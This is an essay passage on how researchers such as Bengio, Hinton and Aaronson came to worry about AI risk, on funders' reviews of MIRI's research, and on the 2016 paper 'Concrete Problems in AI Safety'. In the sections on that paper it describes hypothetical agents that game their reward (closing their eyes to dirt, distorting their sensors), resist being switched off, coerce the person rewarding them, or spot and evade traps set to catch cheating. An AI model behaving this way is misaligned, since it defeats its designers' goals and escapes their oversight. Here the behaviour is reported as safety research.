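The story that Russell was dismissed also rests on Krueger's memory of his own circle. Russell reported at the time that senior people in AI who had never shown concern in public were privately taking the issue very seriously. A survey that Bostrom conducted among the 100 most cited AI researchers gives this some support. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level AI would be bad on balance or catastrophic, according to *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, which Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe wrote for MIT Technology Review in 2016 in reply to Etzioni.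 The figure includes harms well short of extinction, and highly cited AI researchers did not all work on deep learning. Still, the survey suggests that Montreal was more dismissive than the field as a whole.

### Bengio and Hinton change their minds

Russell's argument reached Bengio in 2019, when he read a preprint of Russell's book *Human Compatible*. Until then, he told Obsolete, he might have said that people would simply build AI systems to do what they wanted. The book began to persuade him that this was not so easy. But in his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalled that he had grasped the danger only "intellectually". He still believed that AI research was on a good course and that existential risk would become relevant only in the distant future. So although he had accepted much of the argument,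 written in plain prose by a colleague he respected, he went on with his work.

According to the essay, Bengio changed his mind after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was impressed by its command of language. GPT-4 then reasoned better, apparently because of more computing power, longer training and more or better data rather than any new design principle. Bengio had thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, but he now estimated 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. He read more about AI safety only after this, and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He also thought a lot about his grandson, who was not yet two.

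Bengio described his response to ChatGPT as a gradual change over the winter and spring. His account is more detailed, and probably more accurate, than TIME's description of his reaction on encountering it as "visceral". It also fits a remark he made in 2012, recalled in University Affairs' *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’* (2024), that a mouse's brain was infinitely more intelligent than any algorithm. He added, "But ask me again in 10 years".

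Bengio gives two reasons for the delay, and the one about timing is well documented. He writes in his essay that the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that it was hard to feel threatened by them, and that if human-level AI was far off, it would probably work quite differently, which made it hard to design safeguards in advance. He had already said something very similar about the state of the technology in 2016, so he did not invent this reason afterwards.

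Bengio's other reason, which he has given more and more often, is that he did not want to know. He told Obsolete that he, like many others, had avoided looking in uncomfortable places. In December 2025 Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying "I should have seen this coming much earlier". A month later Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix for AI’s biggest risks*, reported that he called it "motivated cognition", in which people shut out thoughts that threaten their idea of who they are. This reason is harder to check, because someone who has come to believe that his life's work may be dangerous has reason to look for a fault in his earlier self, and in 2016 Bengio had respectable technical grounds for his opinion. Still, it is similar to the explanation about incentives, with pride in one's work in place of funding and status.

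In these accounts Bengio says he had hardly looked at the arguments, and he does not blame the way LessWrong or Bostrom presented them. His remark about science fiction suggests that the subject's image made it easier to dismiss. If he would otherwise have turned to safety in 2015, the field lost eight years of his work and perhaps the work of some of his students. Little in his testimony suggests that better writing from the early community would have prevented this.

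Hinton changed his mind in the same months. In May 2023, after leaving Google, he told The New York Times that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or even longer, but no longer thought so. One of his reasons, as Bengio explains in his essay, was that digital hardware lets machines pass on what they have learned many orders of magnitude faster than people, who convey about 39 bits a second in speech. A machine that used only the principles of human intelligence would therefore still overtake humans. In an Associated Press story in Fortune (2023), Hinton said he was "not sure there is a solution" to the danger. Bengio told the agency that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton but more optimistic.

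At the end of that month both men signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as Fortune (2023) reported. Krueger says he initiated the statement. He had been arguing with AI researchers for ten years, and Bengio thanked him in the acknowledgements of the August essay. His persistence may have helped, but Bengio does not say so when he explains what changed his mind.

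LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, saw the same advances in AI, but Goldman reports that he does not think today's systems pose catastrophic risks. According to GZERO Media's *AI's existential risks*, Bengio says that he and LeCun agree the danger is possible but disagree about how soon it might come and whether industry can contain it. The arrival of better systems therefore cannot fully explain why some researchers became worried and others did not. LeCun's position at Meta gave him an incentive to play down the risk, but Hinton had worked for Google and changed his mind anyway.

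Bengio now leads LawZero, a non-profit he launched in June 2025 to develop AI that makes honest predictions and has no goals of its own. He told Goldman that this work had raised his optimism "by a big margin". He also spends much of his time trying to persuade other people. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, he said that it worked to spend hours with someone, almost one-on-one, and show them the evidence against what they believed. Newspaper articles and television appearances, he said, were not enough. Krueger had tried something like that with Bengio in 2015, when there was much less evidence.

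## How outside researchers and funders judged MIRI's work

Most of the researchers who replied to Kruel or argued with Krueger had read little of the early community's work. A few outsiders had read much of it, because they had to decide whether to fund it or had followed it for years. They complained that the work was wrong or irrelevant, that outsiders could not follow it, and that it gave outsiders nothing to do. Only the last two are problems of style that could have lost the community recruits. If the work was wrong, clearer papers would have let more people see that.

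### Karnofsky's critique of 2012

Holden Karnofsky took AI risk seriously well before he thought the Singularity Institute deserved money. In June 2010, GiveWell (2010) published his view that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject, but that the institute was not a strong choice for donors.

Two years later, Karnofsky (2012) explained why in a long post on LessWrong. He had read most of Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, enjoyed them, and talked at length with the institute's supporters. In the first of his three objections to the theory, he supposed that the institute had built an AGI with a goal it could formally argue was safe, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them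 along the way.

Next, he argued that an AGI need not act on its own. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. He thought an AGI could work the same way, as a tool, and that this would be much safer and would let people experiment. He thought the institute was assuming that an AGI would be an agent, which carries out the best plan itself. Finally, he thought future AI would probably differ so much from what the institute imagined that its theory would be irrelevant. He compared some of the work to designing Facebook before the internet existed.

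Karnofsky also criticised how the institute dealt with people who disagreed. He thought it cared more about people naturally drawn to its views than about critics and the unconvinced. When others rejected its arguments, it often seemed to conclude that they were less rational instead of improving the arguments. Its staff spent much of their time on LessWrong posts and rationality training, which did not engage "the sort of people most likely to be crucial for building AGI".

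Muehlhauser read a draft of Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* and largely agreed, saying that its complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not answered clearly in writing. In the post's comments, he recalled that when he became executive director and phoned the institute's advisers, most of them said nobody from the institute had ever asked them for advice. Another commenter wondered whether an institute that had neglected the standard books on running a non-profit might also be neglecting the basics when it disagreed with mainstream AI researchers.

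In a longer reply, Muehlhauser wrote that the institute had not tried very hard to win impressive endorsements. He said it had concentrated on building a movement because it lacked the money and people for a serious research team. So the institute was recruiting in these years, but mainly from readers of its essays and the audience at its conferences.

Yudkowsky responded to the argument about tools by saying that a program that only makes suggestions still needs a rule for choosing good ones, and the rule can go wrong. If the program recommends a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, people may be unable to check that the resulting protein will fold as predicted. He also pointed out that plenty of software already acts without human approval, such as the software that runs factory robots or trades shares in microseconds.

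Both men argued in plain English and understood each other, but they still disagreed about how advanced AI would work. Better writing would not have resolved that, but it might have helped less persistent readers. Karnofsky had read everything that supporters recommended, yet he got a clear answer to his main objections only after publishing a long critique. An ML researcher with the same doubts would have had little reason to put in that much effort.

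### The reviews of 2016

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, led by Karnofsky, had to decide how much money to give MIRI. Few people had the background to judge the research, so the foundation organised its own review. MIRI named five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy, all in agent foundations. At the foundation's request, MIRI favoured work by newer staff, because more money would mainly pay for new hires.

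Four technical advisers reviewed MIRI's work for Open Philanthropy: Jacob Steinhardt, Dario Amodei, Christopher Olah and Paul Christiano, who had moved into AI safety from the theory of quantum computing. Steinhardt and Amodei had already told MIRI of their doubts at the October 2013 meeting. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student were external reviewers. Daniel Dewey, the foundation's programme officer for AI risk, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

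The external reviewers answered questions about novelty, correctness, significance and clarity, and estimated how long others would need to produce similar results. The advisers judged whether each paper addressed a real obstacle to safe AI and how promising it was compared with other approaches.

Open Philanthropy published reviews of three of the papers in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" describes software that can reason about programs that check proofs about other proof-checking programs, to any chosen depth. "Inductive Coherence" is about logical uncertainty, such as how likely a very distant digit of pi is to be 7. "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" is about learning to predict the results of computations when they arrive later and later.

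| Paper | Clarity | Difficulty, according to external reviewers | Promise for AI safety, according to advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-Producing Reflection | "Exceptionally well-written" | About 20 people in the world had the background to start at once | "Fairly typical" in one review, "less promising than usual" in the other |
| Inductive Coherence | "Written clearly" in one external review, "could be clearer" in the other | No estimate | Between "no special claim to relevance" and "less promising than usual" |
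| Asymptotic Convergence | "Could be much better written" in one external review, "generally pretty well-written" in the other | From a day or two for a competent graduate student to a couple of weeks for an expert | "No special claim to relevance" or "less promising than usual" |

High ratings for clarity did not reliably come with high ratings for promise. An external reviewer praised the writing of the first paper and considered the result an important milestone. One adviser thought it was probably MIRI's most impressive work but was "really unexcited" about it as safety research. The adviser expected future AI systems to reason mostly by rules of thumb, so they would not run into the problem the paper addressed. Another adviser found "Inductive Coherence" significantly better written than the average conference submission but also doubted that it would help.

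An external reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" gave more detailed objections. The reviewer said that the method was extremely slow, and that a user who stopped it early would probably have no way of knowing how far its answer was from the final one. The reviewer also saw no reason to want the particular properties MIRI had chosen. After skimming two or three other MIRI papers, the reviewer described their authors as smart people with "no real computer science sensibilities". This reviewer was a computer scientist who worked on a neighbouring topic and was enthusiastic about the general area, but MIRI had not interested them in its problems.

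The reviews also show that a well-written paper could fail to convey its connection to safety. The adviser who praised the writing of "Inductive Coherence" noted that the paper did not even suggest that it was about safety, and that MIRI's blog post did not explain the connection either. A researcher who came across the paper could have understood every theorem without learning that there was a safety problem to work on.

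"Asymptotic Convergence" shows how distance from machine learning affected the work itself. One external reviewer found gaps in the main proof and complained that the paper reintroduced, in unclear notation, a framework that ML researchers already had. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, MIRI's executive director, Soares (2016), admitted that the proof was a bit lax and the notation stranger than necessary, because "we aren't natives to this subfield". MIRI then published clarifications. But Soares rejected the suggestion that a simple standard method would have been enough, since the paper included an example where that method fails.

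Open Philanthropy reported that reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the proof-checking paper as the main exception. It said the total output was about what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It had considered $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers.

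Open Philanthropy also made the most direct accusation by any informed funder that MIRI had put off potential recruits. It believed that MIRI had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, and that others had become reluctant to work on safety for fear of being associated with MIRI. MIRI staff saw this before publication. The foundation was in a good position to know, since its staff and advisers talked to researchers on both sides, but it named nobody and gave no numbers. It also credited MIRI with inspiring, assisting or incubating other researchers who seemed to be doing useful work, so the net effect on recruitment could have been positive or negative.

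### MIRI's choice of problems

Soares's main defence was that MIRI had chosen these problems because they did not suit established methods. He agreed that research on the flaws of existing learning algorithms was worthwhile, but thought the ML community was well placed to do it without MIRI. In his view, a small non-profit could add more by working on problems that academics would not. This was a reasonable way to divide up research but a poor way to recruit, because it left MIRI with the problems that ML researchers were least equipped to work on.

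Before external reviewers assessed two of MIRI's papers, Soares gave "Inductive Coherence" a 60% chance of a "meh" and "Asymptotic Convergence" only an 8% chance of a "good". He expected people to say that the mathematics was correct but that they did not quite understand what problem it was meant to solve. He thought the papers were interesting mainly together, because the obvious methods for achieving their two goals were incompatible. He also found it very hard to convey the mathematical intuitions behind MIRI's choice of problems.

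Yudkowsky had a different idea of what would bring people in. In an email that Soares published with his comments, he wrote that the benefit came mainly from "posing understandable problems crisply enough so that people can see they are open". His example was the off switch, which people joke might be dangerous to hold. Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute then proposed a way to make an AI indifferent to being switched off. The proposal failed, but a student who had seen it would know there was an unsolved problem. Yudkowsky expected simple ideas like this to win over future graduate students.

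By that standard, papers whose purpose was unclear even to sympathetic reviewers were of little use for recruitment. MIRI had also been slow to write down the simpler kind of problem. In October 2013, thirteen years after he co-founded the institute, Yudkowsky said one of his next tasks was to describe "a bunch of open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible", perhaps with a first draft on Facebook, according to Open Philanthropy's transcript.

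### Dewey's assessment and the grant of 2017

Dewey set out his own view of the agenda in 2017. He had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and knew the subject, but he had often talked with MIRI without hearing a clearly stated reason for its approach, so he wrote down the best case he could. The argument was that, for many kinds of advanced AI, people will be unable to intervene once the system is capable enough. If its designers have no satisfying account of how it should reason and make decisions, they will probably make many mistakes, and even small ones could be catastrophic. Researchers should therefore start by finding such an account.

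Dewey accepted much of this, but he doubted that MIRI's kind of theory would describe the systems people actually built. He knew of no case where a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone fix a real AI system. He gave a mature version of the theory about a 20% chance of helping significantly if researchers did little other work on alignment. He lowered this to about 10% once he allowed for other work, such as training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. He expected parts of his assessment to turn out wrong.

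He also considered whether style could explain why so few AI researchers supported the agenda. He thought it explained some of it, since MIRI was outside academia and wrote about its motives in an unusual way. But he gave three reasons to doubt that it explained most of it:

- The reviewers had generally summarised the papers accurately, and some had praised the proof-checking paper. He would have expected cruder and more dismissive reviews from people who were reacting to MIRI's manner.
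- The technical advisers understood why alignment mattered, and he had talked with them at length. He was fairly confident that their opinions came from technical judgement.
- Researchers had taken up other topics that MIRI had proposed, such as how to specify human values and how to build systems that accept correction. These came from the same institute with the same reputation.

The third reason is the most informative because it compares how outsiders received different ideas from the same source. It suggests that researchers could ignore MIRI's reputation when they saw a problem they could use. The advisers' opinions are weaker evidence, since most of them worked in machine learning and might be expected to prefer its methods. Dewey also gave MIRI's work on decision theory as an example on the other side. He believed it was a significant advance in philosophy, yet few professional philosophers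 had taken it up, which he blamed on social dynamics and poor communication.

Later that year, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced a grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. The main reason for the increase was a very positive review of "logical induction", MIRI's newer method for handling logical uncertainty. The 2016 review had included logical induction as its fifth result, before MIRI had written it up. The new reviewer was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning. In 2016 the foundation had found nobody comparable who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

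The foundation was still sceptical of the research on balance. It also increased its funding because it had by then made other grants in the field, and worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach. Still, the review shows that an excellent ML researcher could read agent foundations and admire it. But a foundation with money and contacts had to search for a long time to find one such reader, which suggests that there were few of them.

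### Scott Aaronson and the need for feedback

Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist in Austin, had the mathematical training that MIRI looked for and had known its argument longer than almost any other outsider. In late 2022, he said in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* that he had become aware of the community around 2006. Many readers of his blog were also reading Yudkowsky's essays as they appeared, and he and Yudkowsky "bounced back and forth". Yet Aaronson kept his distance from the movement for about 16 years.

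He was willing to suppose that a superintelligent AI might one day decide to kill everyone, and that people would be powerless to stop it. But he asked, "What do you want me to do about it?" In his experience, scientific progress needs experiments or a rigorous mathematical theory. Quantum computing had the theory, so people could prove theorems about machines that nobody had yet built. Alignment seemed to him to have neither. Researchers would then have no way to learn that they had taken a wrong path, and they might end up working on whatever their leaders called important. He saw a severe risk of "cult-like dynamics" in this.

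Karnofsky had made a similar objection in 2012, and some people inside the field now agree with part of it. In 2024 the research organisation FAR AI interviewed 17 AI safety experts, and several said the movement's mistakes included relying too much on abstract argument and being too insular. The interviewer had invited MIRI staff, the people most likely to defend the abstract approach, but none was available. The experts had also all joined the field, so their answers are better evidence about its habits than about what kept others out.

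MIRI's answer to Aaronson is that some problems have to be understood before there are systems to test. If an advanced system can resist correction, its designers may not get a second attempt. Soares accepted that real systems would rely on rules of thumb, but argued that rules approximating something that does not work probably will not work well either. Mathematics also provided some of the feedback that Aaronson wanted. Yudkowsky and a colleague could show, without building anything, that Armstrong's proposal for the off switch failed.

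MIRI had theorems too, and in 2016 Soares predicted that someone of Aaronson's calibre would be at least a little excited to see "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence" together. But a theorem in quantum computing applies to machines whose physics is already well understood. MIRI's theorems applied to idealised reasoners, and no proof could show that future AI would resemble them, so MIRI could use mathematics to find wrong answers but not to check whether it was asking a useful question.

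MIRI's answer is a good reason to start early, but it does not address Aaronson's objection, because a problem can be urgent and still offer no way to recognise progress. Researchers with other good problems to work on will tend to avoid such a problem, even if they accept MIRI's argument.

Aaronson changed his mind when he saw GPT-3, which writes text, and DALL-E, which makes images. He thought these systems were not dangerous in themselves, but people could test safety measures on them and see which worked. In 2022 he took a year's leave to join OpenAI and study what theoretical computer science could do for AI safety. He still did not accept what he called "orthodox" alignment, and described himself as belonging to a "reform" version.

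His testimony fits both the timing explanation and the complaint that outsiders had nothing to do. Even a well-written essay could not have given him a language model to experiment on in 2006. But he dated the change to the previous three years, and useful experiments were possible before that. In 2016 one of Open Philanthropy's reviewers had pointed to work on Q-learning, a popular method for training systems by reward that tends to overestimate how well things will turn out. Researchers had found the flaw, designed a correction, and shown that the correction improved modern deep learning systems. The reviewer gave this as an example of what good research on reliable reasoning should look like, and ML researchers already knew how to do such work.

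## The 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers spent part of 2016 judging MIRI's papers. That June they also published their own list of safety problems, together with John Schulman of OpenAI, then a new non-profit laboratory, and Dan Mané of Google Brain, Google's deep learning group. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described five ways machine learning systems could cause accidents and suggested experiments on each that researchers could begin at once.

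### The cleaning robot

The paper's running example is a fictional robot that cleans an office. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a rule called the reward function (a type of objective function) calculates a numerical reward. The robot learns to collect as much reward as it can, regardless of what its designers intended.

Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where the design went wrong. If the designers write down the wrong objective, a robot may cause side effects or exploit loopholes ("reward hacking"). If they can judge its work well but only with great effort, they need "scalable supervision" (also called "scalable oversight"). Even with the right objective, the robot may do harm while learning (safe exploration) or when conditions differ from those it learned in (distributional shift).

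### Side effects

A side effect is damage to something the objective leaves out. In the paper's example, a robot has to carry a box across a room, a vase stands in the way, and the reward depends only on the box. Knocking over the vase saves time and doesn't reduce the reward. The designers could subtract points for a broken vase, but an office contains too many other breakable things to list. The paper therefore explores a general penalty for changing the environment.

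Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot gets 10 points for delivering the box and loses 1 point for each step. The direct route takes 4 steps and breaks the vase, and the detour takes 6. The direct route earns 6 points and the detour 4, so the robot breaks the vase. Now subtract 3 points for every object that has changed since the start:

score = task points − 3 × *d*(*s*, *s*₀)

Here *d* is the number of objects whose condition in the final state *s* differs from the starting state *s*₀. Both routes move the box, but only the direct one breaks the vase. The direct route now scores 6 − 6 = 0 and the detour scores 4 − 3 = 1, so the robot takes the detour.

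This penalty fails when someone else changes the room. If a colleague comes in and puts a cup on a desk, the cup counts as a change, so the robot can avoid the penalty by taking one extra step to stop her. The paper's second version of the penalty compares the final state with the state the room would have reached if the robot had stood still. The cup would have been on the desk anyway, so the robot is now penalized only if it stops her.

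| What the robot does | Task points | Score, compared with the start | Score, compared with standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight and breaks the vase | 6 | 6 − 9 = −3 | 6 − 6 = 0 |
| Goes round | 4 | 4 − 6 = −2 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| Goes round and stops the colleague | 3 | 3 − 3 = 0 | 3 − 6 = −3 |
| Stands still | 0 | 0 − 3 = −3 | 0 |

Under the first penalty, the robot does best by stopping the colleague, and under the second, by going round the vase. If the second penalty is below 2 points per object, though, the direct route is still best, and if it is above 4, doing nothing is best.

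Amodei and colleagues also point out that standing still is a poor baseline for a robot that is already carrying something heavy, since stopping suddenly may do damage. The result also depends on how the designers describe the room, since a spinning fan could count as one unchanging object or as a constant stream of changes. As a first experiment, they propose a simulated room in which an agent has to move a block past vases whose positions change with every attempt. This would test whether an agent with a general penalty learns to avoid the vases without being told to.

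### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. If the robot's reward depends on how little mess it sees, it can close its eyes. If it earns points for each mess it cleans up, it can make more messes to clean up. In ML terms, the designers care about the actual state of the office, but they calculate the reward from the robot's imperfect observations of it, and the robot can change those observations without cleaning anything.

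A measure can also work well until a system starts to maximise it. A cleaner who uses more bleach has usually cleaned more, but a robot that gets points for using bleach can earn them by pouring it down the drain. Engineers had already seen such results. In one case, an evolutionary algorithm meant to design a circuit for keeping time produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argues that such failures have common causes and are a proper subject for research, not just mistakes by careless designers.

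Amodei and colleagues proposed an experiment based on the "delusion box", which Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had described at a 2011 conference on AGI. The box lets an agent distort its perceptions so that it appears to be doing well. Amodei and colleagues wanted more realistic versions, such as a physics simulation in which an agent could bend the light around its sensors. An agent with a good learning method would keep pursuing the goal outside the box.

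### Scalable supervision

Scalable supervision is the problem of getting a system to do what people want when they can check only a little of its work. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives the example of an office cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones. The robot could ask everyone in the office about every object, but people wouldn't want a robot that interrupted them so often.

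The paper frames the problem as semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees its reward in only a small share of episodes, which are complete attempts at the task, but researchers judge it on all of them. It therefore has to learn which easily observed signs, such as visible dirt on the floor, predict the reward and when it can rely on them.

In the simplest proposed experiment, an agent does the standard exercise of balancing a pole on a moving cart. Researchers would show the agent its reward in a random 10% of episodes and see whether it learned almost as fast as one that always saw it. Amodei and colleagues expected this to succeed and suggested Atari video games next, where an agent might learn to read the score on the screen. In a harder variant, the agent could alter the displayed score without changing the real one, which brings back reward hacking.

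### Safe exploration

An agent that learns by trial and error must sometimes take actions whose results it can't foresee. Many systems do this by choosing actions at random some of the time. In a video game the worst outcome is a lost life, but the cleaning robot might put a wet mop into an electrical socket.

Designers often deal with this by hand, for example by programming a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works only when they can list the dangers in advance. More general methods either change the agent's objective to give extra weight to the worst outcomes or keep the agent in situations from which it can recover. ML researchers had studied safe exploration more than the other four problems, though mostly without deep neural networks.

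The paper proposes a collection of small simulated worlds, each with different dangers. A careless agent would run into the dangers, but they would follow patterns that a better agent could learn to predict. The long-term aim is a single agent design that avoids catastrophe in every world.

### Distributional shift

Distributional shift occurs when the data a system encounters in use differ from the data it learned from. The robot may have learned in a factory to use harsh chemicals, which could do a lot of damage in an office. The paper's goal is a system that often performs well on the new data and can detect when it is performing badly.

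Suppose, again with invented figures, that a speech recogniser gets 5% of words wrong in clean recordings and 30% in noisy ones. If 10% of the training recordings are noisy, its average error on them is 7.5%, but if half the recordings are noisy in use, its error is 17.5%. A developer who knows both proportions can predict this increase by weighting each training example *x* by *p*\*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*), so that each noisy recording counts five times. But the method assumes that the correct answer for a given input has the same probabilities in both settings, and the paper warns that nobody can test this assumption with unlabelled data.

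Some of the authors had seen speech recognisers make confident mistakes on noisy recordings. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed training a recogniser on a standard dataset and testing it on noisy and accented speech. It would pass if its confidence matched its accuracy, even if that accuracy was poor.

### What the paper kept and left out

Much of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" restated the early community's ideas in new language. Yudkowsky's AI that fills the universe with smiling faces has the same flaw as a robot that closes its eyes to dirt, since in both cases the designers chose a proxy for what they wanted. The section on side effects credits Stuart Armstrong, who had asked LessWrong readers in 2012 for help with the mathematics of "reduced impact". It also mentions the problem of an agent that keeps people from switching it off, which it calls interesting in its own right.

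Distributional shift has a similar history. At the October 2013 meeting with Steinhardt and Amodei, according to the transcript from Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky said he distrusted testing because an AI might behave well in 10,000 simulations, but its first real use would not be another draw from the same distribution. He was thinking of a system that had become superintelligent and so faced conditions nobody had been able to test. The 2016 paper makes the same statistical point about factory floors and accented speech.

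The biggest change was to describe the harm as accidents, which the paper defines as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may result from poor design. This put AI safety alongside safety problems in other kinds of engineering. Readers could agree that accidents were worth preventing without believing that human-level AI was close, or even possible.

The paper doesn't discuss human extinction. It mentions superintelligent agents with badly specified goals as an example of the "extreme scenarios" that had dominated public debate. Amodei and colleagues thought researchers could discuss accidents productively without these scenarios, and that raising them could lead to imprecise speculation. They wrote that the risk of larger accidents was harder to judge, but that it was worth developing methods that would still apply as systems became more powerful.

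"Concrete Problems" also left out the general argument for instrumental convergence, though two passages come close to it. One describes how an agent rewarded by a person may have an incentive to coerce or harm that person to get more reward. The other suggests planting weaknesses as traps to catch an agent that tries to cheat. It adds that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise a trap, avoid it and still do harm in less obvious ways. An ML researcher could easily have missed both passages, because they appear in long lists of causes and remedies.

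### The six authors

In its review of related work, the paper presents MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute as part of a "futurist community". It describes MIRI's work as more philosophical and says that neither institute had focused much on modern machine learning. Most of the paper's authors had known the early community for years, though the review could suggest that they had come to the subject independently.

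Steinhardt had been proposing something like this paper since at least 2013. At the October meeting he offered to write up a problem he had heard about from Christiano, that of how an AI with unlimited computing power could learn a goal it did not know at the start. He said he was much more excited about this problem than about the Löbian obstacle. In the January 2014 conversation that MIRI published, he advised Muehlhauser to start from poorly engineered systems and society's growing reliance on autonomous ones, and then ask how to avoid unacceptable software errors. In June 2015 he published an essay on the short-term and long-term challenges of AI safety.

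Christiano had worked with MIRI. A MIRI workshop in November 2012 produced a mathematical framework for systems that reason about their own probabilities, and he was still developing it a year later. By 2015 he was writing essays on how to control AI systems. The paper names his essays and Steinhardt's as inspirations, and its section on scalable supervision draws heavily on one of his. A grant from the Future of Life Institute supported his work on the paper.

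Amodei had attended the 2013 meeting as a biophysicist and then moved into machine learning. He worked on speech recognition at Baidu and later joined Google. Christopher Olah, known for visualising what neural networks learn, had met him several years earlier, when Olah was 19 and Amodei was a postdoc. They had adjacent desks at Google Brain.

Less is on record about what drew Schulman and Mané to safety. Schulman at least brought standing as an expert in reinforcement learning, the field whose methods the paper relied on most. The other four were the advisers and friends whom Karnofsky (2016) mentioned, without naming them, when he recommended the paper to Open Philanthropy's readers in a piece also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

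The acknowledgements, too, include people from both the AI risk community and machine learning. Amodei and colleagues thank Shane Legg, Laurent Orseau and David Krueger for detailed feedback. They also thank Jessica Taylor of MIRI and Marcello Herreshoff, who had worked with Yudkowsky on the Löbian obstacle, along with leading deep learning researchers such as Ilya Sutskever and Ian Goodfellow.

The early community had interested several people with the skills to write an ML paper, and they wrote "Concrete Problems" after deciding that MIRI's approach was wrong. This makes it hard to describe the community and ML as two separate camps. Any estimate of how many recruits the community lost should therefore give it some credit for the paper and for the people the paper later attracted. But the original group was unusual because they kept talking to MIRI for years despite disagreeing with it.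 Others with the same doubts may have left after one conversation.

### Why they wrote it

The announcements gave modest reasons for the paper. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, wrote that Google expected AI to be overwhelmingly beneficial, and that a responsible developer should think through the risks. He found most earlier discussion of safety "very hypothetical and speculative" and wanted to base the discussion on real ML research. In OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), Christiano and Greg Brockman noted that many ML researchers wondered how much safety research could be done yet. They hoped the paper would inspire more people to do this research, so recruitment was a stated aim from the start.

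Amodei gave a longer explanation that August in an interview with Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (Conn, 2016, *Transcript*). He said his interest began with the brittleness of neural networks. A speech recogniser could be nearly as good as a person at understanding clear American speech but terrible with other accents. At Google he saw the consequences of a photo program that had labelled black people as gorillas. He said reinforcement learning then made such failures more serious, because it was starting to control physical systems such as the power supply in data centres.

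In the same interview he said he had long known the work of Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found it thought-provoking, but that researchers should for now stick to the kinds of systems people were building. Relevant ML papers existed, but they were scattered, often old, and tied to particular applications. He wanted to fill the gap between those papers and what he called visionary thinking about the far future.

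Amodei's concern about AGI is clearer in *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, a summary by the programmer Jeff Kaufman (2017). Amodei divided intelligence into predicting, acting and having goals, and said that researchers had mostly worked on the first two. If AGI arrived while people still had little experience in specifying complex goals, they might get those goals wrong. The sooner one expected AGI, the more urgent the work was. But he also wanted safety research to be worth doing as ordinary machine learning, even for people who didn't care about the long term, because this would let researchers test their ideas and keep the work useful.

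Kaufman asked why altruists should pay for such research if industry needed it anyway. Amodei replied that it had short-term benefits but larger long-term ones, so companies would tend to do too little of it. He added that the field had more promising directions than researchers, so what got done depended heavily on what individuals found interesting. If so, attracting even a few people to a topic could have made a real difference.

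The founders of the AI company Anthropic, who include Amodei and Olah, discussed the paper more frankly in a later conversation, *Building Anthropic*. Amodei joked that he had started the paper to put off other work, and said that grounding safety in current ML was then "almost a strange idea". Another speaker, evidently Olah, called the paper almost a political project, at a time when many people did not take safety seriously. The aim was to collect problems that researchers already considered reasonable and to find credible authors at several institutions. He talked to about 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing the paper.

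So the choice of problems was partly tactical. The authors seem to have left out extinction partly because they knew how their colleagues would react. That doesn't make their stated reasons insincere, since Amodei had been sceptical of MIRI's approach well before he had a paper to promote.

### Reception

Amodei told Baum that the response had been more positive than he expected. The press treated the paper as the work of serious engineers. His best example among AI researchers was Oren Etzioni, who had dismissed fears about superintelligence but told a journalist that these were "the right people asking the right questions". Amodei thought critics like Etzioni had objected mainly to vagueness about how anyone could work on the problem.

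Etzioni's reaction seems to be only weak support for the style explanation, because the paper had changed the claims as well as the style. He could welcome research on cleaning robots and still reject everything Bostrom had written about superintelligence. A test of style alone would have presented the argument about extinction in the language of machine learning, which this paper did not do.

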